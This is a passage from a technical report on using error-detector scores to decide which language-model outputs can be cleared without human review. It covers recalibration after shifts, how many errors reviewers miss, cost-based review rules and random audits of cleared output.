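Hu calls the results of a common ranking and a ranking within each collection broadly similar, and concludes that clearing by confidence does more than drop the hardest collections. The figures support that conclusion, but OLMo's gap of more than five points is substantial. In one collection, OLMo missed 94% of the harmful texts and was highly overconfident, so a common ranking probably clears many of those mistakes before sounder decisions in other collections. For Qwen2.5-7B, ranking within each collection raised the risk slightly, because it forces the system to clear half of even the hardest collection. An operator can find out which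 case applies by drawing both curves from the same labelled data.

### A new generator version or another model

A new version of the generator can make an old threshold wrong even if its answers are no worse. In the two-normal example, with a base error rate of 20% and an AUROC of 0.85, the threshold clears 54% of the answers at 5% risk. If a new version has the same error rate and the same ranking but is more confident about everything, so that all its risk scores drop by half a standard deviation, the old threshold clears 70% of the answers at 7.8% risk.

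In this example, the threshold now sits at a different point on the same risk-coverage curve. The operator can see the jump in coverage without labels, and can bring the risk back to 5% by lowering the threshold until coverage returns to 54%. This repair doesn't work if the update also changes the base error rate or the order of the scores.

Results from Saeed and colleagues suggest that such changes can be large. Their full risk score, which adds further signals to the learned one, cleared 33% and 60% of the shifted answers from the two fine-tuned Qwen3 models at a 10% target. When they refitted and retested the score on the same two models without fine-tuning, no threshold passed. A detector that runs on a commercial service can also change, as Claude Opus 4.7 did in the citation test.

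Moving a detector to a different model is riskier still. A probe has to be retrained, because another model's hidden states differ in meaning and often in size. Other detectors will run unchanged but may not work as well. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (Mittal and Mittal, 2026) compared four detectors on two 3-billion-parameter models, both compressed to four bits per parameter. On trivia questions answered by Llama-3.2-3B, a simple measure of word overlap between sampled answers came first, with an AUROC of 0.836, and semantic entropy came last, with 0.691. On Qwen2.5-3B, semantic entropy came first, with 0.892, and word overlap came third, with 0.873. The rank correlation between the two orders was −0.80.

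This is weak evidence that rankings reverse between model families. Each model answered 200 questions, and the labeller marked only 12 of Llama's answers and five of Qwen's as correct, so the margins of error overlap widely. Ranking four detectors at random would also produce a correlation of −0.80 or lower one time in six. The labels relied on exact matches and word overlap, and they look doubtful because a slightly larger Qwen model answered 52% of the trivia questions correctly in Phillips and colleagues' test. Mittal and Mittal's advice to test a detector again on the model it will be used with is still sound, but Phillips and colleagues' test supports it better than the audit does, since the best detector differed between models there too.

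### Noticing a shift without labels

An operator who watches the incoming questions can detect some shifts before anyone labels an answer. Saeed and colleagues tested several monitors on streams whose subject matter changed after 200 questions. One monitor added up how far each new input was from the calibration inputs in the model's internal representation. It raised an alarm in 97% to 98% of the streams that switched fully to new subjects, on average within about a dozen questions of the switch.

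The same monitor almost never detected a shift when the subject stayed the same and only how often each option was correct changed. Monitors based on the model's confidence missed these shifts too, because each question still resembled earlier ones. Counting how often the model chose each option detected 95% to 99% of them, after about 36 questions. It also gave false alarms in 6% to 10% of the streams without a shift, above the researchers' intended limit of 5%. Free text has no fixed options to count, so an operator would have to count something else, such as topics.

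An alarm doesn't identify a safe threshold. Saeed and colleagues had their system switch to a stricter threshold that was certified in advance. On the MMLU streams, the smaller model's risk was 9.9% with the switch and 27% without it, but it still exceeded the 10% target in 44% of the streams. The larger model's risk was 12.5% with the switch and 16% without it, and it exceeded the target in 84% of the streams. No monitor of this kind can detect the changed refund policy, because the questions, answers and scores all stay the same.

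### Reweighting the old labels

If only the mix of questions has changed, the operator may be able to reuse the old labels. Each calibration answer gets a weight w, the share of its kind of question in the new stream divided by its share in the calibration set. The estimate of the new risk is then

reweighted risk = (sum of w over the cleared errors) / (sum of w over all cleared answers)

In the billing example, each billing answer gets a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and each tax answer gets a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. The calibration set had 8 errors among 400 cleared billing answers and 22 among 200 cleared tax answers, so the estimated error rate is (3.2 + 35.2)/(160 + 320), or 8%, which matches the true rate. The operator can then lower the threshold until the estimate falls to 5%. Yao and colleagues suggest similar weights for DelistBench when only the new mix is known, followed by a test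 on new records.

Reweighting makes the labels less informative. By the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², the 600 cleared answers carry as much information as 400 unweighted ones. If only 5% of the calibration questions had been about tax, the estimate would depend on about 20 cleared tax answers, each with a weight of 16. Reweighting could not correct the estimate if the calibration set had no tax questions.

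The method also requires the right weights, and it requires the chance of error on each kind of question to stay the same. With two topics, the operator can find the weights by counting the questions on each, but with free text someone has to decide which differences between questions matter. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, study how to certify both a maximum risk and a minimum coverage under covariate shift. They prove that if the operator knows only an upper limit on the weights, no amount of data is enough in general. Their practical method therefore assumes that the operator has divided the questions into groups in advance and that the weight is constant within each group.

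Even then, certifying a threshold takes a large sample. In one simulation, a procedure given the weights could always certify a threshold with a total sample of 16,384, while one that had to estimate them needed 1,048,576. The two procedures also differ in other ways, so estimating the weights accounts for only part of that factor of 64.

Liu and colleagues also tested the method on real questions, with labels from SQuAD and new questions about news articles from NewsQA. They required at least 60% coverage at no more than 10% risk. The method certified no threshold in any of the 2,000 trials, 1,000 with Llama-3-8B and 1,000 with the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This was correct, because the largest coverage possible at 10% risk was about 5% for Llama and 21% for DeepSeek. A simpler rule without a guarantee approved a threshold in 99.9% of the Llama trials, and 27.8% of the cleared answers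 were wrong.

The cases where the method certified no threshold are only weak evidence in its favour, since a method that never certified one would have done as well. In a larger simulation, the method certified a threshold in only eight of 1,024 settings, compared with 583 for the version given the weights.

### Calibrating again on fresh labels

The most general remedy is to label a random sample of the new answers and set the threshold again. This works whether the mix, the generator or the refund policy has changed, because the new labels reflect all three. Each reset takes as much work as a full certification, and the new threshold holds only until the next change. Random audits of cleared output can show whether it still holds.

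A small sample can give an unreliable threshold. Saeed and colleagues fine-tuned their models on three new tasks and then certified a threshold for each, using 160 labelled examples and a 10% risk target. On one task, where the old thresholds had cleared nothing, the new ones cleared 44.5% of the smaller model's answers at 4.5% risk and 67% of the larger model's at 3.5%. On another, they cleared five of the smaller model's answers, two of them wrong, and 22 of the larger model's, six of them wrong. On the third, they cleared nothing. These figures come from a single training run.

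Labels from more varied material may make a threshold last longer. Saeed and colleagues calibrated on four familiar tasks and two deliberately different ones. When they applied the stricter of the two resulting thresholds to every input, their full risk score missed the 10% target in only three of the 27 tests for one model and two for the other, the fewest of any rule that still cleared a useful share. For the larger model, this lowered coverage from 60% to 53%. They found the rule only after looking at the results, so it needs a separate test.

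The labels for the new material also have to be right, and a labelling rule that worked on the old questions may fail on the new ones. Mittal and Mittal also ran their four detectors on TruthfulQA, using a common automatic labeller that compares an answer's words with lists of reference answers. All the AUROCs fell to between 0.46 and 0.59, close to chance. The labeller had marked about 60% of the answers correct, while published accuracies for models of this size are below 30%. Mittal and Mittal therefore blame the labeller, although some of the detectors may have failed too, since models often repeat the misconceptions in TruthfulQA consistently. An operator who recalibrated with such labels would set the threshold using data in which some errors count as correct answers, so people should check a sample of the new labels first.

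## What must human review still cover?

In the two-normal example, a detector with an AUROC of 0.85 and a generator with a base error rate of 20% let an operator clear 54% of the output at 5% risk. Reviewers have to read the other 46%, which contains most of the errors, and they will miss some.

### The queue for 10,000 outputs

Out of 10,000 outputs, 2,000 are wrong. The system clears about 5,400, of which 270 are wrong. The other 4,600 or so go to human review and include the remaining 1,730 errors, so 38% of the review queue is wrong, almost twice the base error rate of 20%.

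Clearing 54% of the output therefore saves less than 54% of the work. If it takes two minutes to check an output and another five to correct a wrong one, reviewing everything would take 500 hours and reviewing only the uncleared outputs would take 297, a saving of about 40%.

*Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (Marques, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) describes a wider gap in a Portuguese programme that repays households for energy-saving home improvements. Reviewers had a checklist of more than 80 items for each of about 80,000 applications. GPT-4o read the invoices and declarations, and the system marked an item as needing no verification if the document matched what the applicant had entered. In a test on 200 samples, reviewers could skip about 76% of the checks, but their productivity rose by only about 20% once the system was in use. The skipped checks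 were probably the quick ones, and some reviewers lost confidence in the tool after seeing false alerts. Marques and colleagues report that 88% of the outputs were accurate, but not how many of the skipped items were wrong, so the selective risk is unknown.

### How many errors reviewers miss

If reviewers find and correct every error in the queue, only the 270 cleared errors remain, or 2.7% of all output. If they catch 80%, another 346 errors remain, which raises the overall error rate to 6.2%. The reviewed text would then have an error rate of 7.5%, higher than the 5% in the cleared text. To keep the overall rate at 5%, reviewers would have to catch about 87% of the errors in the queue.

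In several experiments, people caught far fewer errors. In 2025, Biro and colleagues had 20 primary care physicians check 18 AI-written replies to patients' messages, four of which contained errors, according to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The medical reference service epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the physicians did not adequately address the errors, and that they sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. All but one physician sent at least one faulty reply, according to the trade magazine Medical Economics. Yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

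Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion despite evidence against it, may explain part of this. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a suggested rating. The suggestions were correct for the first ten images, which built trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers supplied the suggestions instead of using a working product, so these figures may not carry over to a hospital.

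Training in the use of AI doesn't seem to remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested physicians who could consult ChatGPT's advice or ignore it. The newsletter AI-Rx reports that their diagnostic accuracy was 73.3% when three of the six cases came with faulty advice, and 84.9% when all the advice was sound.

None of these experiments tested people working through a detector's queue, where every output has already been flagged. A warning may make reviewers more careful. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of them deliberately wrong, which is a somewhat higher share of errors than in the queue. One group also saw the model's general accuracy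 and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the group without these cues. The trial can't separate the effects of the two cues, but it is a reason to show reviewers the risk score.

Other findings suggest a warning is not enough. People defer to an AI more when its output is harder to check, and explanations don't reliably help, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education. Reviewers can also miss errors when no AI is involved. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 reviews mentioned a flaw researchers had inserted into a paper.

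The table shows how the miss rate affects the 10,000 outputs, assuming that reviewers catch the same share of errors whichever outputs they review and never introduce an error into a correct one.

| Errors that reviewers catch | Errors left in the queue | Total errors, including 270 cleared | Share of all output | Share if people read everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 270 | 2.7% | 0% |
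| 87% | 230 | 500 | 5.0% | 2.7% |
| 80% | 346 | 616 | 6.2% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 865 | 1,135 | 11.4% | 10.0% |
| 30% | 1,211 | 1,481 | 14.8% | 14.0% |

The bottom row is close to how the physicians performed on the draft replies. Such reviewers would have missed most of the 270 errors in the cleared text anyway, so clearing 54% of the output adds less than one percentage point to the final error rate. Better reviewing would help this operator far more than a better detector.

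An operator therefore needs to know the miss rate. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) presents a framework for the automatic reading of invoices and bank statements. It recommends measuring how often reviewers accept a machine error and how often they change correct output. It also recommends showing reviewers the extracted value next to the part of the document it came from, which should make checking easier. The framework is theoretical, and Lonkar has not tested it on reviewers.

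### 5% of cleared output or 5% of all output

An operator who says "at most 5% errors" may mean 5% of the cleared output (selective risk) or 5% of all output (generalized risk, if reviewers correct every error in the queue). In the example, the second limit allows 500 errors in the cleared output instead of 270. Coverage is then 68% and selective risk 7.4%, as shown in the comparison with conformal abstention. The queue shrinks from about 4,600 outputs to 3,200, but about 17% of the roughly 1,380 additional cleared outputs are errors.

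Customers who get an answer that no one reviewed will care about the 7.4%. The 5% matters more to someone who uses the whole collection, such as a researcher who averages data extracted from 10,000 documents.

When the error limit applies to all output, the share that can be cleared also depends on how many errors reviewers catch. If they catch only 80% of the errors in the text they review, the system can clear only 39% of the output before the final error rate exceeds 5%. If they catch less than 75%, no threshold can meet the limit, because even reviewing everything would leave more than 5% wrong.

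*Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication* (Oni, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) uses 5% to mean 5% of all output. Cancer researchers divide a patient's treatment into numbered lines of therapy, and each time the drugs change, someone has to decide whether a new line has begun. Oni and colleagues had GPT-5-mini make these decisions for 136 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, whose records clinicians had already assessed. A patient's result counted as wrong if any of the model's decisions differed from the clinicians'.

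They then simulated a review in which clinicians check a few patients at a time, starting with those whose decisions have the least support. To measure support, their method groups similar drug changes and counts how often clinicians have overturned the model. The estimated chance that a decision is wrong is

(overturned decisions + 4 × prior) / (reviewed decisions + 4)

where the prior depends on how consistently clinicians decide that kind of change. If they have overturned three of six similar decisions and the prior is 0.3, the estimate is 4.2/10, or 42%. The patient's score is the product of the chances that each decision is right, so five decisions at 95% each give 77%. Every round of review updates the estimates and adds examples to the model's prompt.

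The team measured how many patients clinicians had to review to bring unreviewed patients with wrong outputs down to 5% of all patients. The last column shows the percentage of unreviewed patients whose outputs were wrong.

| Order of review | Patients reviewed | Errors as a share of all patients | Errors as a share of unreviewed patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence from earlier reviews | 44.6% | 5% | 9% |
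| The model's stated confidence | 62.2% | 5% | 13% |
| Random | 81.9% | 5% | 28% |
| Perfect knowledge of the errors | 29.8% | 5% | 7% |

Ordering the decisions by evidence clearly required less review than ordering them by the model's stated confidence, which was at least 8 out of 10 for 96% of decisions. However, a reader who took the 5% as selective risk would think the decisions for unreviewed patients were almost twice as reliable as they were.

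The 44.6% is also a best case, because it uses the clinicians' answers for all patients to find when the error fell to 5%. A real team would have to rely on the method's own estimate, which typically fell to 5% only after 56% of the patients had been reviewed, when the actual error was 2.1%. The simulation also assumes the clinicians make no mistakes, and it uses a single small dataset.

### The last outputs cleared

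In the two-normal example, the 5,000 outputs with the lowest risk scores contain about 222 errors, or 4.4%. The next 400 or so contain about 48 errors, or 12%, which brings the total to 270.

The chance of error exactly at the threshold, 13% in this example, is the *marginal risk*. It comes from the heights of the two bell curves at that point. If φ is the height of a standard normal curve, it is

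0.2 × φ(0.363 − 1.466) / [0.2 × φ(0.363 − 1.466) + 0.8 × φ(0.363)] = 0.127

At the higher threshold, where errors are 5% of all output, the marginal risk is 21%. An operator can estimate marginal risk without assuming bell curves by labeling a sample of outputs with scores close to the threshold. If 13 out of 100 are wrong, clearing a few more outputs like them will add errors at a rate of about 13 per 100, whatever the average error rate is.

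### When is a review worth its cost?

Marginal risk matters because the operator decides about one output at a time. Let h be the chance that an output is wrong, L the cost of an error that goes out and C the cost of a review. Clearing the output has an expected cost of h × L. If the reviewer always finds and corrects the error, reviewing it costs C. The operator should therefore review it when

h × L > C, or h > C/L

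This is Chow's rule, which Franc and colleagues trace to a 1970 paper by Chow. If an error costs as much as 20 reviews, the operator should review every output with more than a 5% chance of being wrong. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states a version of the rule in which the cost of rejection varies by case, so the operator can use different thresholds for, say, opening hours and drug doses.

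In the example, a 5% limit on each output's chance of error leads to far more review than a 5% limit on the average:

| Rule | Highest chance of error cleared | Coverage | Selective risk | Cost of an error at which the rule is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 5% for each output | 5% | 30% | 2.4% | 20 reviews |
| At most 5% of cleared output wrong | 13% | 54% | 5.0% | 8 reviews |
| At most 5% of all output wrong | 21% | 68% | 7.4% | 5 reviews |

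Operators can use the last column to check a target they have already chosen. An operator who sets a 5% error target for cleared output is acting as if an error costs about as much as eight reviews. If an error actually costs nearer to 100 reviews, the operator should clear only about 6% of the output.

Franc and colleagues proved that a fixed risk target and explicit costs lead to the same kind of strategy, but the two thresholds move differently when conditions change. If a new generator halves the base error rate to 10% and the AUROC stays the same, a fixed 5% target raises coverage to 85% and marginal risk to 20%. If the operator instead keeps the cost of an error at eight reviews, coverage rises to 77% and selective risk falls to 3.8%. Under the fixed target, selective risk stays at 5% because more of the outputs that would previously have gone to a reviewer are cleared.

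The difference is largest when the base error rate is already below the target and the operator could clear everything. If a detector can still pick out a few outputs that each have a 60% chance of being wrong, they are worth reviewing when an error costs more than about two reviews.

Chow's rule requires more from the detector than a good ranking, because the operator must know which score corresponds to a C/L chance of error. The scores needn't be accurate probabilities everywhere, though. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that only the side of the threshold matters, so a prediction above an 80% threshold is accepted whether it is 88% or 96% certain. Estimating what an error costs is harder. Few companies know what a false answer costs them, and a customer can check a promised error rate more easily than a cost estimate. A fixed target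 error rate is reasonable in such cases, provided that the operator also looks at the marginal risk.

Lonkar extends the rule to reviewers who make mistakes. In the notation used here, review pays if h > C/L + r, where r is the chance that the output is still wrong after review. The formula treats r as a constant, but a reviewer can only overlook an error that is there, so r should be lower for safer outputs. If reviewers miss a share m of the errors and never add any, review pays when

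h > C / [L × (1 − m)]

Suppose an error costs as much as eight reviews and reviewers miss 20% of errors. Because each review then catches fewer errors, the chance of error above which review is worth its cost rises from 13% to 16%, and the operator should clear 60% of the output without review instead of 54%. An operator with a 5% limit on the errors left in all output would instead have to lower coverage to 39%. An operator who learns that reviewers are unreliable therefore needs to know whether the goal is to minimize total cost or to limit the remaining errors.

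### Severe errors and limited time

Selective risk counts a wrong postcode and a wrong drug dose as one error each. Fraud screening shows how much error counts and actual losses can differ, because each missed fraud has a monetary value. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) tested a system that approves low-risk transactions automatically. In one set of card payments, the fraudulent share of approved money was 3.2 times the fraudulent share of approved transactions. In a set of cryptocurrency transactions, the ratio was only 0.04. If the operator mainly cared about money, a limit on the number of errors would be too lenient in the first case and needlessly strict in the second.

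For financial documents, Lonkar proposes separate limits for each type of critical error, such as wrong amounts, account numbers and plus or minus signs. The operator has to show with an upper confidence bound, not just an observed rate, that each type stays within its limit, so a good overall average can't make up for a failure on one type. This protects against rare, serious errors, but certifying a limit of 0.1% at 95% confidence takes almost 3,000 critical fields without a single error.

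Lonkar adds a cap on the share of documents that go to reviewers. If no threshold satisfies both the error limits and the cap, the system doesn't qualify for automatic processing. In the 10,000-output example, if staff can read only 3,000 outputs a day, the system has to clear the other 7,000, and 7.8% of those would be wrong. The operator would have to hire reviewers, hold back some of the output or accept a higher target error rate, because lowering the threshold alone would only create a backlog.

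When time is short, reviewers may also do better by not starting with the riskiest output. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, rank each output by

review value = risk × ease of correction × impact / cost of review

The ease and impact scores depend on the type of error. A wrong number gets 1 for both, because the reviewer can copy the right one from the source. A conclusion that applies a finding too broadly gets 2 for impact but only 0.09 for ease, because the source may allow more than one correct wording. A wrong number with a risk score of 0.5 therefore has a review value of 0.5, while an overbroad conclusion with a risk score of 0.9 has a review value of only 0.16.

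The test used 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them deliberately wrong. Reviewers could check 144, or 20%. Ranking by risk gave them about 142 wrong answers and ranking by review value gave them 144, but the errors differed. The risk ranking led to about 43 corrections and the value ranking to 102, under the test's rules for which errors the evidence could correct. The share of all wrong answers that stayed uncorrected was 88.1% with the risk ranking and 71.6% with the value ranking.

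That gain depends on counting only corrections, so a reviewer who spots an overbroad claim and withholds it gets no credit. If withholding also counted, the two rankings would be practically equal, and an operator might prefer the risk ranking because the value ranking left more of the serious errors unread. Weighted by impact, the share of errors left unreviewed was 67% under the value ranking, compared with 55% under the risk ranking. In the run that Park and colleagues broke down by error type, none of the overbroad claims reached a reviewer. The ease and impact values are also the researchers' guesses, and raising the two components of ease by 0.2 eliminated the advantage. Ranking by review value therefore makes much more sense when reviewers are there to repair answers than when they are there to stop the worst ones.

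### Why cleared output still needs an audit

The review queue produces thousands of new labels, but they all come from outputs above the threshold, so they can't be used to estimate how many cleared outputs are wrong. Complaints are a poor substitute, because a customer who believes a false answer has no reason to complain. Reviewers are also unlikely to find these errors on their own. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, where they fail to act because the AI didn't prompt them. Omission becomes the normal procedure for cleared outputs, because nothing prompts reviewers to check them.

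Deng proves that better analysis of the scores can't close this gap in the evidence. Two situations can have identical inputs, scores and past labels, even though everything cleared today is right in one and wrong in the other. Since the operator sees the same data in both, no calculation can certify today's risk unless the operator assumes something about how fast the error rate can change.

The remedy is to have people check a random sample of the cleared output. The sample has to be random because outputs chosen for looking suspicious would give a biased estimate of the error rate. The sample size needed depends on how large a change in risk the operator wants to detect. An operator who audits 200 outputs and raises an alarm at 16 or more errors would get a false alarm about 4% of the time if the true risk is 5%, and would detect a rise to 8% only about half the time. Auditing 500 outputs,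 with a similar rate of false alarms, would detect that rise about 85% of the time.

Audits take up reviewers' time, but they can also reduce the total workload by justifying a higher threshold. Deng examined this trade-off with three public collections of transactions, none of which involved language models. The system approves a range of low scores automatically only if recent random audits support it, and everything else goes to an analyst. The condition is

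upper bound on the fraud rate in the audits + allowed change per day × average age of the audits ≤ limit

On the first day of the online payments test, the system had 6,643 usable audits with 85 frauds. The upper bound was 1.91%, just under the 2% limit, so the system approved 2,777 of the day's 3,267 transactions. Analysts handled the other 490 and audited 308 of the approved ones, for a total of 798 reviews.

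That calculation assumed no change in the fraud rate since the audits, which were 15 days old on average. Allowing only 0.01 percentage points a day for such a change would have pushed the total over 2%. Over the whole test, the same allowance reduced the average share of transactions that the system handled automatically from 84% to 71%.

For the online payments, with results arriving after three days, the audit rate affected the total workload as follows:

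| Approved transactions audited | Total share reviewed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 37.6% |

At an audit rate of 5%, there was too little evidence to approve as many transactions, so more went to analysts. Above 10%, the audits took more time than they saved. The best rate depends on the data. For the card payments and the cryptocurrency transactions, a rate of 20% required the least review when results were available immediately. Deng simulated the audits on old data with known outcomes, so the figures also assume that auditors are always right.

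In the 10,000-output example, auditing 10% of the cleared output would add 540 reviews to the 4,600 in the queue. The auditors would find about 27 errors, so the audit would be useful mainly for measuring the error rate. A sample of that size would provide little information about small groups, and an acceptable overall rate could hide a failure like the one on real events in DelistBench.

Auditors miss errors too. If they catch 80% of errors, a true risk of 6.25% will look like 5%, and an operator with a 5% target will believe the system meets it. The operator could estimate the miss rate and correct for it by having a second person independently check part of the audit, or by mixing in outputs with known errors.
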